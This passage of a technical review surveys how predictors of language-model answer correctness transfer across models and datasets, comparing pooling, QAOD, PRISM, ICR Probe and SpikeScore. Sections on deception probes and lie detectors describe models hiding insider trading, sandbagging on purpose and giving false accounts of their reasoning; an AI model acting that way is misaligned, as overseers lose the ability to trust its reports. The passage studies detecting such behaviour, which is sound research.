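Pooling did well in another study that treats each language model as a domain. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether an answer is correct from the question, the answer, and the name of the model that gave it. The prediction takes the same form as P(True).

The study compared specific predictors, each trained on graded answers from one language model, with a general predictor trained on the pooled graded answers of eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Most of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, but the models wrote out full responses averaging 198 tokens. Each model supplied about 10,000 training answers. The test questions were the same for every model, so the general predictor was not trained on another model's answers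 to them.

Xiao and colleagues trained the general predictor on as many examples, and for as many steps, as all eight specific predictors combined. This comparison is fair for a developer who needs to cover all eight models. But the general predictor trained on eight times as many answers as any one specific predictor, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of more varied data from the benefit of more data.

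On average, the general predictor was 2.22 percentage points more accurate and had an AUROC 0.041 higher, with an improvement on all eight models. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Test | Specific predictor | General predictor | Did the general predictor train on this model or dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B on MMLU | 0.857 | 0.890 | yes |
| Gemma3-27B on MMLU | 0.811 | 0.865 | yes |
| Qwen3-8B on MMLU | 0.835 | 0.867 | yes |
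| Phi-3-mini on MMLU | 0.853 | 0.876 | no, new model |
| Qwen3-32B on MMLU | 0.876 | 0.877 | no, new model |
| TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.896 | no, new dataset |

In the last three rows, the general predictor did at least as well as the specific one, even though only the specific one had trained on the target model or dataset. When a developer withholds answers so that at most 5% of those shown are wrong, Xiao and colleagues report that the general predictor gives 10.8% more coverage (the share of questions answered) than a specific predictor and 30.0% more than Llama3-70B's own probabilities.

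Calibration did not transfer as well as ranking. On TriviaQA, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.105 for the general predictor and 0.023 for the specific one. Recalibrating the general predictor with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its gap to 0.031, but this is adaptation because it uses graded answers from the target dataset.

Xiao and colleagues show that pooling can beat training on one domain, but they did not test meta-learning or an invariance penalty. Their general predictor also differs slightly from ordinary pooling because its input includes the language model's name, a domain label much like the domain descriptions that Zhu and colleagues analyse.

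The name mattered little for ranking. When the predictor was given only the question and the chosen option, removing the name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847 and accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. The specific predictor's AUROC was 0.810, so most of the AUROC advantage over it remained without any domain label.

### Why pooling works better on text than on hidden states

Text means much the same whichever language model wrote it. If a question asks for the capital of France, "Paris" is correct whether it comes from Llama or Gemma. A single rule for judging answers can therefore be right in every domain, and Zhu and colleagues prove that pooled training is enough under that condition.

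A predictor that reads text can also use its own knowledge to judge whether an answer is correct. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did. When they hid the answers to make this knowledge less useful, the two models were about equally accurate at predicting Llama's success (78.2% and 77.6%), so a model had no clear advantage in judging itself in these experiments.

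Hidden states have no such common meaning across models, because training gives each model its own arrangement of internal features. There is no reason for the hundredth number in a Llama hidden state to represent the same thing as the hundredth in a Qwen hidden state. Deng and colleagues tested this on three models with hidden states of the same size. Probes worked well on the model they were trained on but were close to chance on the other two.

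Suppose each of two models has a single direction that indicates correctness, and the two directions are unrelated. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/64, so a probe trained on one model would detect almost none of the signal in the other. Training on more models wouldn't help if their directions were also unrelated to the new model's. This is consistent with SAPLMA's average AUROC of about 0.52 on new models after training on five or six others. An invariance penalty on the same probe would have the same problem, because the models may not share a direction that indicates correctness.

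Closely related models are a partial exception. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) trained a detector on hidden states from Goat-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model, and tested it on Llama2-7B. The detector beat chance at every layer but did much worse than one trained on Llama2-7B's own hidden states.

CHORD reduces this problem by using relations between hidden states. For example, if one model's coordinates were a rotated version of another's, the distance between two tokens' hidden states would be the same in both. In a preliminary experiment, Deng and colleagues trained a small classifier on one language model and tested it on another. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52 with raw hidden states, and between 0.69 and 0.73 with relations computed by a fixed formula across tokens, layers and blocks.

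That change of input raised AUROC by about 0.2, more than twice the gain from meta-learning. The pooled version of CHORD averaged 0.727, about the same as the fixed formula, even though it used a much larger network and five or six source models instead of one. The comparison is rough, because two of the five pairs in the preliminary experiment came from the same family. Still, it supports Deng and colleagues' explanation that the pooled network learns shortcuts specific to its source models and that meta-learning discourages them.

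For a developer who wants to cover new language models, processing every model's answers with one fixed model may be simpler than reconciling the models' hidden states. We don't know which approach is better, because Deng and colleagues did not include a predictor trained on pooled text among their baselines, and the two studies use different models and questions. When a developer has one language model and several question datasets, the hidden states share the same coordinates, but their relation to correctness may still change from one dataset to the next.

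### IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL and DANN

A limited search found no study that trained a correctness predictor with IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL or DANN and compared it with pooling on the same data. It also found no test of V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss between domains. This does not show that the methods fail, because researchers may never have tried them or may not have published their results.

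Two recent papers address a related but different question. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) trains a detector on one domain and tests it on several others, so a domain-generalization method would not have multiple source domains to compare. *TruthPrInt* (2025) studies models that describe images, and projects the hidden states of the training and test domains into aligned subspaces. This is domain adaptation because it requires hidden states from the test domain.

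*Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) has the most suitable data setup. It treats six question-answering datasets as domains and holds out each in turn, using the other five as sources. But its baselines are five existing hallucination detectors, including a version of SAPLMA with special prompts. Comparing detectors that differ in both inputs and training can't isolate the value of domain labels.

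CHORD's success with Feature-Critic also doesn't show whether the other methods help. The critic scores each source model's features separately, so it has no direct counterpart to CORAL's comparison between sources or to IRM's constraint. Feature-Critic keeps an extra loss only to the extent that it helps on a held-out source, while IRM and CORAL apply a fixed penalty whether or not it helps.

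## Tests of removing domain information from hidden states

A developer can also seek invariance by changing the predictor's input instead of the training loss, removing or replacing the parts of the hidden state that differ between datasets and then training as usual. This can fail if dataset-specific cues remain or if information about correctness is removed with them. Researchers also delete directions from hidden states to map truth directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the generality of those directions is disputed. The methods below instead aim to make a predictor transfer.

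### Subtracting the question from the answer

QAOD (question–answer orthogonal decomposition), which Yao and colleagues released in May 2026, comes closest to a test against pooling, because its baselines train on the same pooled data. At each layer it takes the hidden state $h_Q$ at the question's last token and the hidden state $h_A$ at the answer's last token, and computes

$$v=h_A-c\,h_Q,\qquad c=\frac{h_A\cdot h_Q}{h_Q\cdot h_Q}.$$

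The subtracted term is the component of the answer's state that lies along the question's. For example, if $h_Q$ is (3, 4) and $h_A$ is (5, 0), then $c$ is 15/25, or 0.6. Subtracting $c h_Q$, which is (1.8, 2.4), from $h_A$ leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to $h_Q$.

This removes only one direction out of thousands, but a different one for each question. A linear probe with weights $\theta$ shows why that could help, because its score becomes

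$$\theta\cdot v=\theta\cdot h_A-c\,(\theta\cdot h_Q).$$

The probe scores the answer and then subtracts $c$ times the score it would give the question. If moving from trivia to biology shifts the hidden states of the question and the answer by the same vector, most of the shift cancels when $c$ is close to 1. A linear probe trained on the two states concatenated could learn a similar subtraction, but only with the same $c$ for every answer.

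QAOD also changes which features the predictor uses. Yao and colleagues give each layer a Fisher score, the squared distance between the average features of right and wrong answers divided by the spread within the two groups. They pick 15 layers that score well and differ from one another. Within each of these layers, they keep the dimensions that account for 90% of the total Fisher score and feed them to a small neural network.

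The training set pooled answers from TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about a passage) and Natural Questions, and the test set was BioASQ. The table shows AUROCs on BioASQ. SINdex, in the last column, needs no training because it samples ten answers to each question and measures how closely their meanings agree.

| Language model | SAPLMA | P(IK) | QAOD | QAOD's lead over the better of the two | SINdex |
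|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.592 | 0.451 | 0.722 | 0.13 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.568 | 0.557 | 0.756 | 0.19 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.767 | 0.18 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.636 | 0.661 | 0.775 | 0.11 | 0.814 |

Against the stronger baseline on each model, the paper's method has a largest lead of 19 points. The paper reports a gain of up to 21 points over the best baseline, but that figure compares the method with SAPLMA on Qwen3-14B, where P(IK) did better than SAPLMA.

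QAOD lost little in transfer. When Yao and colleagues trained it on BioASQ itself, its AUROC was only about 0.02 higher than in the table, whereas SAPLMA's was 0.17 to 0.26 higher. They also tested a version of QAOD that adds the question's hidden state back as a separate input. It had the highest AUROC on all 16 combinations of model and dataset when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but it transferred to BioASQ less well than QAOD on all four models.

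SINdex still did better than QAOD on every model. It requires generating ten extra answers per question, while QAOD adds about 2% to the time needed to generate a single answer. A developer who has enough compute for the extra answers has little reason to prefer QAOD on this evidence.

The table comes from a single random seed. Yao and colleagues repeated the test with five seeds on the two Qwen models, leaving out P(IK). On Qwen3-14B, QAOD averaged 0.777 and SAPLMA 0.514. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the averages were 0.768 and 0.724, which reduces QAOD's lead on that model from 0.14 to 0.04. SAPLMA's results had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across seeds, so its score in the table was low by chance.

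BioASQ is also the only held-out dataset. This choice is reasonable because Azizian and colleagues found that probes mostly failed to transfer between factual questions and BioASQ. But the questions in all four datasets ask for facts, and Yao and colleagues leave mathematical reasoning to future work. They already had graded answers for all four datasets, so they could have held out each in turn by retraining only some small networks.

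### How much the projection itself adds

QAOD differs from SAPLMA in its layers, dimensions and network as well as in the projection. To separate these, Yao and colleagues kept the Fisher selection and changed only the input. These are the AUROCs on BioASQ, with SAPLMA's five-seed average for comparison:

| Input | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (average of five seeds) | 0.514 | 0.724 |
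| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.724 |
| Answer, with a random direction removed | 0.642 | 0.726 |
| Question only | 0.711 | 0.730 |
| Question and answer, without projection | 0.699 | 0.761 |
| Answer, with the question's direction removed (QAOD) | 0.767 | 0.775 |

The projection raises AUROC by 0.11 on the smaller Qwen model and 0.05 on the larger one, compared with using the answer alone. On the smaller model, more than half of QAOD's lead over SAPLMA comes from changes other than the projection. On the larger one, the projection accounts for the whole lead, because the answer-only version does no better than SAPLMA.

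Removing one random direction from thousands should change almost nothing, and the resulting score is close to the answer-only score. Its standard deviation, about 0.016, is a rough estimate of the noise. QAOD's advantage over joining the question's and answer's states clearly exceeds this noise on the smaller model (0.07) but not on the larger one (0.014).

The question-only result is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that variation between domains concentrates in the question's direction. On BioASQ, a probe given only the question predicted correctness better than one given only the answer. The question's state seems to carry some information about difficulty that also applies in biology, and QAOD discards part of it.

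Yao and colleagues also measured how much domain information the projection removes, using linear CKA, which here shows how closely the features align with a label on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all layers, alignment with the label "BioASQ or a source dataset" fell from 0.21 to 0.11 on the smaller Qwen model and from 0.27 to 0.15 on the larger one. Alignment with correctness fell from 0.099 to 0.068 on the smaller model and barely changed on the larger one. The smaller model still gained more from the projection, so CKA is a poor guide to how much a probe will benefit. Removing the remaining domain information would not necessarily help, because of the base-rate limit on matched features.

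### Keeping a few principal components

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, discarded far more of the hidden state. Their probes detect deception rather than error. A model that is lying, unlike one making an honest mistake, may have the right answer available. Their results are therefore evidence about how probes transfer, but not about correctness prediction itself.

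Logistic regression was trained on 231 responses that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave in role-playing scenarios with an opportunity to lie. GPT-4o had labelled 59 of these honest and 172 deceptive. The classifier was tested on three datasets. In Insider Trading Report, Llama plays a trader and decides whether to admit using inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden its use of inside information and must say whether it used any. In Sandbagging, it is told to do badly on some tasks on purpose.

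Yoo and Skapars projected each hidden state onto the first 100 principal components of the training data, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the data's variation each one captures. A probe on the full hidden states had AUROCs of 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 on the three test datasets. Probes trained on each test dataset's own labels, using only the 100 components, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The components therefore contained the information needed to predict the labels, but the probe learned the wrong direction from the role-playing data.

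They then searched for a better subset by starting with no components and repeatedly adding the one that most improved AUROC on the test dataset. They always fitted the probe's weights to the role-playing data. Between 8 and 15 components were enough to reach 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging. Because the search uses labels from the test dataset, it gives an upper bound, much like DomainBed's oracle selection.

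To choose components without those labels, they showed GPT-5-mini the eight training responses that scored highest on each component and the eight that scored lowest. GPT-5-mini described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component received a rating above 6. A probe on the 19 components rated 6 in both runs had an AUROC of 0.881 on Insider Trading Report and 0.662 on Sandbagging. This closes 78% of the gap between the full-state probe and the upper bound on the first dataset, but only 25% on the second.

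A probe on the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both datasets. Yoo and Skapars use this as a control for the number of components, but it is a weak control. The nine components that the role-playing probe weighted most heavily are all among the first 12 by variance, so the control keeps the components that transferred badly. Probes on random sets of 19 components would show how much of the gain comes from having fewer weights to fit to 231 responses.

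The three test datasets also show little sign of sharing one transferable subspace. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on all the labels in each test dataset, it selected 13, 7 and 15 components. No component appears in all three sets, and only five appear in two. If sets of those sizes were drawn at random from 100 components, about four components would appear in two sets. Different components can substitute for one another, so low overlap doesn't prove that the useful directions differ, but a subset chosen for one new domain may not work for another.

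This experiment uses only one source dataset, so it can't compare component selection with pooling. A developer with several source datasets could run the same search on a held-out source instead of the test dataset. That would make the search a domain-generalization method, which she could compare with a pooled probe that uses all the components and a well-tuned penalty on large weights.

### Aligning subspaces with unlabelled data

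*TruthPrInt* aligns subspaces with ComnHallu, a domain-adaptation method that needs no labels from the test domain. The paper's detector detects objects that a model mentions when describing an image but that aren't in the image.

ComnHallu first centres each domain's hidden states on that domain's own average and scales each one to length 1. It then finds the 64 directions with the most variance in each domain. Write these as the columns of $K_{\text{train}}$ and $K_{\text{test}}$, and treat a hidden state $h$ as a row of numbers. The detector's inputs are

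$$h\,K_{\text{train}}\ \text{ in training},\qquad h\,K_{\text{test}}K_{\text{test}}^{\top}K_{\text{train}}\ \text{ in testing}.$$

The second expression keeps the part of a test state that lies within the test domain's own 64 directions, then represents it in the training domain's coordinates.

*TruthPrInt* changed both the model and the image collection between training and testing, for example by training on MiniGPT-4's states and testing on LLaVA-1.5's. It plots the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate and finds that alignment improves transfer, but it gives no AUROCs. In a later test, the full system used a detector trained on MiniGPT-4 and reduced the share of Qwen2-VL's captions with an invented object from 12.0% to 6.2%. The system also rewrites captions as the model produces them, so this reduction doesn't measure alignment's contribution.

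For a correctness predictor, the obvious baseline would be a pooled probe trained after subtracting each dataset's mean from its hidden states, since this centring alone might account for most of the gain from removing domain information. However, centring also matches features across datasets, so it could harm calibration when the share of correct answers differs between them.

### Signals that vary less between datasets

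Other researchers replace the usual hidden state with a signal that they expect to behave more consistently across datasets. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRISM, which wraps each statement in a question about whether the statement is true. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of that question. The question is meant to make the language model compute something about truth just before the probe reads its state.

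The PRISM researchers computed the direction from the average hidden state of false statements to that of true ones in each of Azaria and Mitchell's six topics. The cosine between two topics' directions, which is 1 when they coincide, averaged 0.46 without a prompt and 0.79 with one. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, SAPLMA trained on one topic and tested on the others averaged 65.6% accuracy, or 77.4% with PRISM.

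PRISM also helped with some changes of grammar between training and testing. With training on plain affirmative statements, PRISM raised accuracy on negated statements from 48.6% to 73.5%, but it raised accuracy on statements joined by "or" only from 50.3% to 53.3%.

Most of these tests use ready-made statements. When LLaMA2-7B-Chat wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA, PRISM raised SAPLMA's AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.06, depending on how strictly the answers were graded. The prompt was also chosen using labels from all six topics, including the held-out ones. This probably affects the size of the gain more than its direction, because all ten candidate prompts did better than no prompt with a simpler probe.

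*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) discards nearly all of the hidden state and keeps one number per layer, the ICR score. Each layer adds an update to a token's hidden state, partly from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and partly from a feed-forward network, which adds knowledge stored in the model's weights. The score compares two distributions over the tokens in the context, one for how much attention the layer gives each token and the other for how strongly the update points toward each token's hidden state. A low score means that the two match, which suggests that attention drove the update, while a high score suggests that the feed-forward network did.

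The probe averages these scores over tokens and feeds one number per layer to a network with fewer than 16,000 weights. Across four question datasets, moving from a familiar dataset to an unfamiliar one lowered its average AUROC by 8.6%, slightly less than the 10.2% drop for SAPLMA. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also show that the average score at each layer is nearly the same on all four datasets. This result concerns only the distribution of the input, and a score with a stable distribution can still relate to correctness differently in each dataset, as the unstable cue did in the two-cue example.

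SpikeScore, from *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, uses a longer conversation. After the language model answers, a script keeps asking follow-up questions until there are 20 replies, and SAPLMA scores each one. If $S_k$ is the score of reply $k$, then

$$\text{SpikeScore}=\max_k\left|S_{k+1}-2S_k+S_{k-1}\right|.$$

SpikeScore uses only the sudden changes in SAPLMA's scores, which may themselves be badly off on a new dataset. Scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 in a row give 1.3, while a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 gives 0. The idea is that a model that starts with a wrong answer is more likely to contradict itself later, whatever the subject.

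The same paper compares all three signals on six datasets, including two of mathematics problems. It trains each detector on one dataset, tests it on the other five and averages the AUROCs over all train-test pairs.

| Language model | SAPLMA | InterrogateLLM | PRISM with SAPLMA | ICR Probe | SpikeScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.569 | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.746 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.576 | 0.702 | 0.703 | 0.744 | 0.786 |
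| Qwen3-8B | 0.571 | 0.670 | 0.703 | 0.738 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.579 | 0.683 | 0.707 | 0.744 | 0.787 |

All three signals transfer far better than SAPLMA's ordinary hidden states. ICR Probe beats SAPLMA by about 0.17 here, much more than expected from the results in its own paper, perhaps because these datasets differ more from one another. SpikeScore beats ICR Probe by 0.001 to 0.044 and requires 19 extra replies for every answer. PRISM only matches the training-free InterrogateLLM on Llama-3.1-8B, so its training on graded answers brought no benefit there.

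*Beyond In-Domain Detection* also gives a lower bound of 0.775 on SpikeScore's AUROC. The bound rests on three measurements from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to a mixture of the test datasets. Wrong answers had an average SpikeScore more than twice that of right ones, and a standard deviation at most 2.5 times as large. For right answers, the standard deviation was at most 0.2 times the average. A standard inequality (the one-sided Chebyshev bound) then gives

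$$\text{AUROC}\ge\frac{1}{1+(1+2.5^2)\times0.2^2}\approx0.775.$$

This bound applies to the mixture, and AUROC can be higher on a mixture than on the datasets within it. When SAPLMA was trained on CommonsenseQA, its average AUROC over the five separate datasets was 0.745 for the same language model. The bound also doesn't cover new datasets, where the three measurements could give different results.

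### Adding pooled training to the comparison

The experiments with PRISM, ICR Probe and SpikeScore do not show that these signals outperform pooled training, because every detector in the cross-dataset tests was trained on a single dataset or topic. A SAPLMA network trained only on trivia may rely on cues that it would have learned to ignore if its training data had included a few mathematics answers. Pooling might therefore close much of the gap in the table above without changing the detector's input.

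The six datasets in *Beyond In-Domain Detection* would be enough to test whether more varied training data changes the results. The paper trained each detector on 2,000 answers from a single dataset, or fewer for SVAMP, which is smaller. A researcher could instead train SAPLMA and the three signals on 400 answers from each of five datasets and test them on the sixth, rotating the held-out dataset. The training set would still have 2,000 answers, so any change from the single-source results would come from the variety of the data rather than the amount.

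If pooled SAPLMA rose from 0.58 to around 0.78 on Qwen3-14B, pooling would match SpikeScore with much less computation. If SpikeScore kept its lead when both methods used the pool, its signal would be adding something that varied training data does not provide. QAOD's result on BioASQ is weak evidence for the second outcome, since its projection improved on an answer-only baseline trained on the same pool. But that pool held three fairly similar datasets, so it was not a strong test of pooling.

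Researchers could also apply GroupDRO or Feature-Critic to ordinary hidden states from the same five-dataset pool. This would compare changing the input with changing the training method on the same answers, which none of these studies has done.

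## Whether more varied training data improves transfer

A developer can also change the training data while keeping the training method and the predictor's input the same. If she pools graded answers from more kinds of question, a cue that works in only a few datasets should lose influence, as the unstable cue did in the two-cue example once a third source contradicted it. There is fairly good evidence that more varied data helps, with some clear exceptions. Some results also suggest that variety matters more than the training method, but there is much less evidence for this.

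### A probe trained on 41 datasets

Liu and colleagues made the main early case for varied training data. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, from sentiment analysis to arithmetic. They trained on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks and tested on eight datasets from the other three, which were short-answer questions, summarization and sentence completion.

They fitted two kinds of probe, logistic regression and mass mean, to the outputs of selected attention heads. Mass mean involves no optimization. Its weight vector $\theta$ is the average hidden state of the correct examples minus that of the wrong ones, and it labels an answer with hidden state $h$ correct if $\theta\cdot h\ge 0$.

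A logistic-regression probe trained on TruthfulQA alone, as in several earlier studies, was 82.3% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54.4% across the eight test datasets, where chance is 50%. Asking LLaMA2-7b-chat whether each answer was correct scored 63.3%. The table shows average accuracy (%) on the eight test datasets for each set of training data.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Mass mean | Fine-tuning the whole model | Asking the model |
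|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4 | 50.7 | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| 41 datasets from the 14 other tasks ("cross-task") | 69.2 | 70.5 | 77.7 | 64.8 |
| Those 41, plus the other datasets in the test task ("cross-domain") | 71.4 | 69.5 | 76.1 | 66.1 |
| All datasets, including the test dataset ("in-domain") | 79.1 | 71.6 | 85.2 | 68.7 |

The last column involves no training. It changes only because the example questions in the prompt came from different datasets.

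Training on the 41 datasets instead of TruthfulQA raised the logistic-regression probe's average by 14.8 points. The probe improved on all eight test datasets, with gains ranging from 3.5 points on Natural Questions to 28.4 on CNN/Daily Mail summaries.

Overlap between the training and test data explains little of this gain, and neither does GPT-4's writing style. The training pool included versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA in which GPT-4 had rewritten the short answers as full sentences, so two of the test datasets had closely related data in training. Without those two, the average gain is 16.4 points, slightly larger than before. GPT-4 also wrote many of the false answers in both the training pool and the test sets, so a probe could have learned to recognize its style. But the gain was 16.0 points on the four test datasets where the wrong answers came from ready-made options,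 against 13.6 on the four where GPT-4 wrote them. The limit noted earlier still applies, since none of these wrong answers were LLaMA's own mistakes.

GPT-4's style may matter more in the last row of the table, where training on the test dataset itself added another 9.8 points for logistic regression. More than half of that gain came from the two summarization datasets. On XSum, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 90.2%. GPT-4 wrote the false summaries using an instruction adapted from HaluEval, the collection where wording alone was nearly enough to tell which answers were correct.

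Once the pool held 41 datasets, training on other datasets from the test dataset's task helped little. It raised logistic regression's score by 2.1 points and lowered mass mean's by 1.0.

Results on other language models varied. On Mistral-7b, the cross-task mass-mean probe reached 77.1%, compared with 64.3% for the better of two baselines that need no trained probe. On LLaMA2-13b-chat, a probe trained on 41 datasets had little advantage over asking the model. The mass-mean probe reached 73.9%, compared with 72.7% for asking the model, and logistic regression did no better than asking.

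### Variety or volume

A pool of 41 datasets also contains far more examples than one dataset. Liu and colleagues ran two experiments that help separate the effect of variety from the effect of volume. In the first, they gradually increased the number of training tasks to 14, and accuracy on the held-out tasks generally rose. Each new task also added examples, so variety and volume grew together.

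The second experiment used all 41 datasets and varied the number of examples from each. Training on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800, so the amount of data probably explains little of the rise in the first experiment.

Comparing across experiments leads to the same conclusion. A probe trained on ten examples from each of 41 datasets did much better than the TruthfulQA probe, even though its 410 examples were fewer than the roughly 800 that the TruthfulQA probe could have trained on. However, the better probe relied on more than 410 labelled examples, because Liu and colleagues chose the attention heads using 100 validation examples from each dataset, about 4,100 in all, and tuned two other settings on additional labelled data from the training tasks. A developer who graded only ten answers per dataset would have to choose the heads some other way.

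None of these comparisons separates the number of datasets from their variety. Doing so would require comparing the varied pool with a pool of 41 similar datasets, such as 41 trivia collections. The single-source baseline is also unusual, because TruthfulQA's questions target common misconceptions. A probe trained only on TriviaQA might have transferred better, which would shrink the 14.8-point gain.

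### One task against four

Kadavath and colleagues ran a smaller version of this test in 2022. They trained P(IK), which predicts from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly, first on TriviaQA and then on a mixture of four tasks: TriviaQA, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, which involves predicting the last word of a passage. These results are for their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25.

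| Test task | In the four-task mixture? | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, TriviaQA only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | yes | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | yes | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | yes | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | yes | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | no | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

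Only the last row measures transfer to a task that neither predictor had trained on. The middle three rows show that a predictor does better on a task after training on it, which is useful to a developer but isn't transfer to a new task. In the first row, adding three unrelated tasks to the training data did not worsen predictions on trivia.

AUROC on GSM8K rose by 0.128, a large gain. But the training mixture included arithmetic, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, so the gain could come from that one related source rather than from variety. Kadavath and colleagues did not test the mixture without arithmetic or hold the number of training examples fixed.

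Calibration on GSM8K also improved, but the predictor went from mostly underconfident when trained on trivia to overconfident when trained on four tasks. A developer who withheld answers rated below a fixed probability would have withheld too many with the trivia-trained predictor and too few with the four-task one. Kadavath and colleagues warn that the Brier score is somewhat misleading here, because the model got most GSM8K problems wrong and a predictor can score well just by giving low probabilities.

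### Sixteen datasets, tested on new subjects

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained a correctness predictor on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets and tested it on MMLU, which was not among them. The training data contained almost no social science, yet the predictor did about as well on MMLU's social-science questions as on the other subjects.

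As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the number of graded answers mattered less than one might expect. About 1,000 were almost as useful as 20,000, and each extra answer helped less after about 5,000.

Kapoor and colleagues never varied the number of datasets, so their results show that pooled training can transfer but not how much variety contributes. They did vary the method while keeping the data fixed. One version trained a small network on frozen hidden states, much like SAPLMA. Another used LoRA, which adjusts the language model through a small set of added weights, and asked the model in words whether the answer was correct. The LoRA version did better, especially when the model had to write its own answer instead of choosing an option. On open-ended questions, the LoRA version trained on multiple-choice questions even did better than the frozen-state network trained on open-ended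 ones.

Another test measured transfer to code, which was absent from all 16 datasets. On 62 easy programming problems, the LoRA version had AUROCs of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.70 for three language models, compared with 0.57, 0.66 and 0.47 when the untrained model was asked whether its answer was correct. The 0.80 is nearly meaningless because it is for LLaMA-2-7B, which solved only two of the 62 problems. Calibration improved greatly for Mistral-7B and got slightly worse for the other two models.

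Some of what transferred may have been knowledge of which questions are hard. When Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original correctness labels, the LoRA version still did about as well as the frozen-state network. The LoRA version trained on the real answers did clearly better, so it must also have learned to judge answers.

### When combining datasets brought little

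In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) compared training a detector on each of two datasets alone, MedHallu (which covers medicine) and HaluEval, with training it on both. The detector, HaluCheck, is a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters that reads an answer and decides whether it is false.

| Training data | F1 on MedHallu | Accuracy on MedHallu | F1 on HaluEval | Accuracy on HaluEval |
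|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedHallu only | 0.729 | 0.784 | 0.627 | 0.593 |
| HaluEval only | 0.675 | 0.644 | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| Both | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.767 |

Pandit and colleagues take this as evidence that diverse training examples help. The combined detector avoids the large losses that each single-source detector shows on the other dataset, but only because it was trained on both. On HaluEval it did worse than the detector trained on HaluEval alone, despite having about twice as much training data. Elsewhere the paper gives the combined detector's F1 on HaluEval as 0.753, which is still below the HaluEval-only detector's 0.793. On MedHallu, F1 rose by 0.03 and accuracy did not improve.

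The combined detector was also more accurate than the untrained Llama model on three outside datasets, by 2.5 to 6.4 percentage points. Pandit and colleagues don't report how the single-source detectors did on those datasets, so this result isn't good evidence that more varied training data helps.

In the same study, the order of the training examples made about twice as much difference on MedHallu as adding HaluEval did. The main version of HaluCheck trains on easy false answers first and hard ones later. With the same data in random order, the combined detector's F1 on MedHallu fell from 0.759 to 0.694.

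A more recent study found no benefit from combining datasets, though it concerns lying rather than correctness. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings meant to elicit lies from language models. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer when asked neutrally, and used GPT-5 to remove borderline cases. The lies included denying abilities the model had, agreeing with a user's mistake, and giving false explanations of how the model had reached an answer.

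They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on half the types of lie and tested them on the rest. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, with most of the improvement coming in the first 400 examples. On the others it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Combining datasets did not improve transfer to new types.

Variety helped Liu and colleagues but not Hopkins and colleagues, possibly because their pools differed greatly in size. Liu and colleagues had 14 training tasks, while Hopkins and colleagues had half of a much smaller set. The labels may matter more. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of the lie labels, and the types of lie may have little in common inside the model. For example, in one setting a star next to a wrong option leads the model to choose it, and the model then justifies the choice without mentioning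 the star. The model may not have access to the real reason, in which case there would be no internal sign of lying for a detector to find. Transfer did occur between two settings where models hid an ability, one involving text pictures and the other chess.

Pooling data from two domains can't create a shared signal if none exists. This may also explain why pooling six tasks did not make Azizian and colleagues' correctness probes transfer.

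### Data sources in image models

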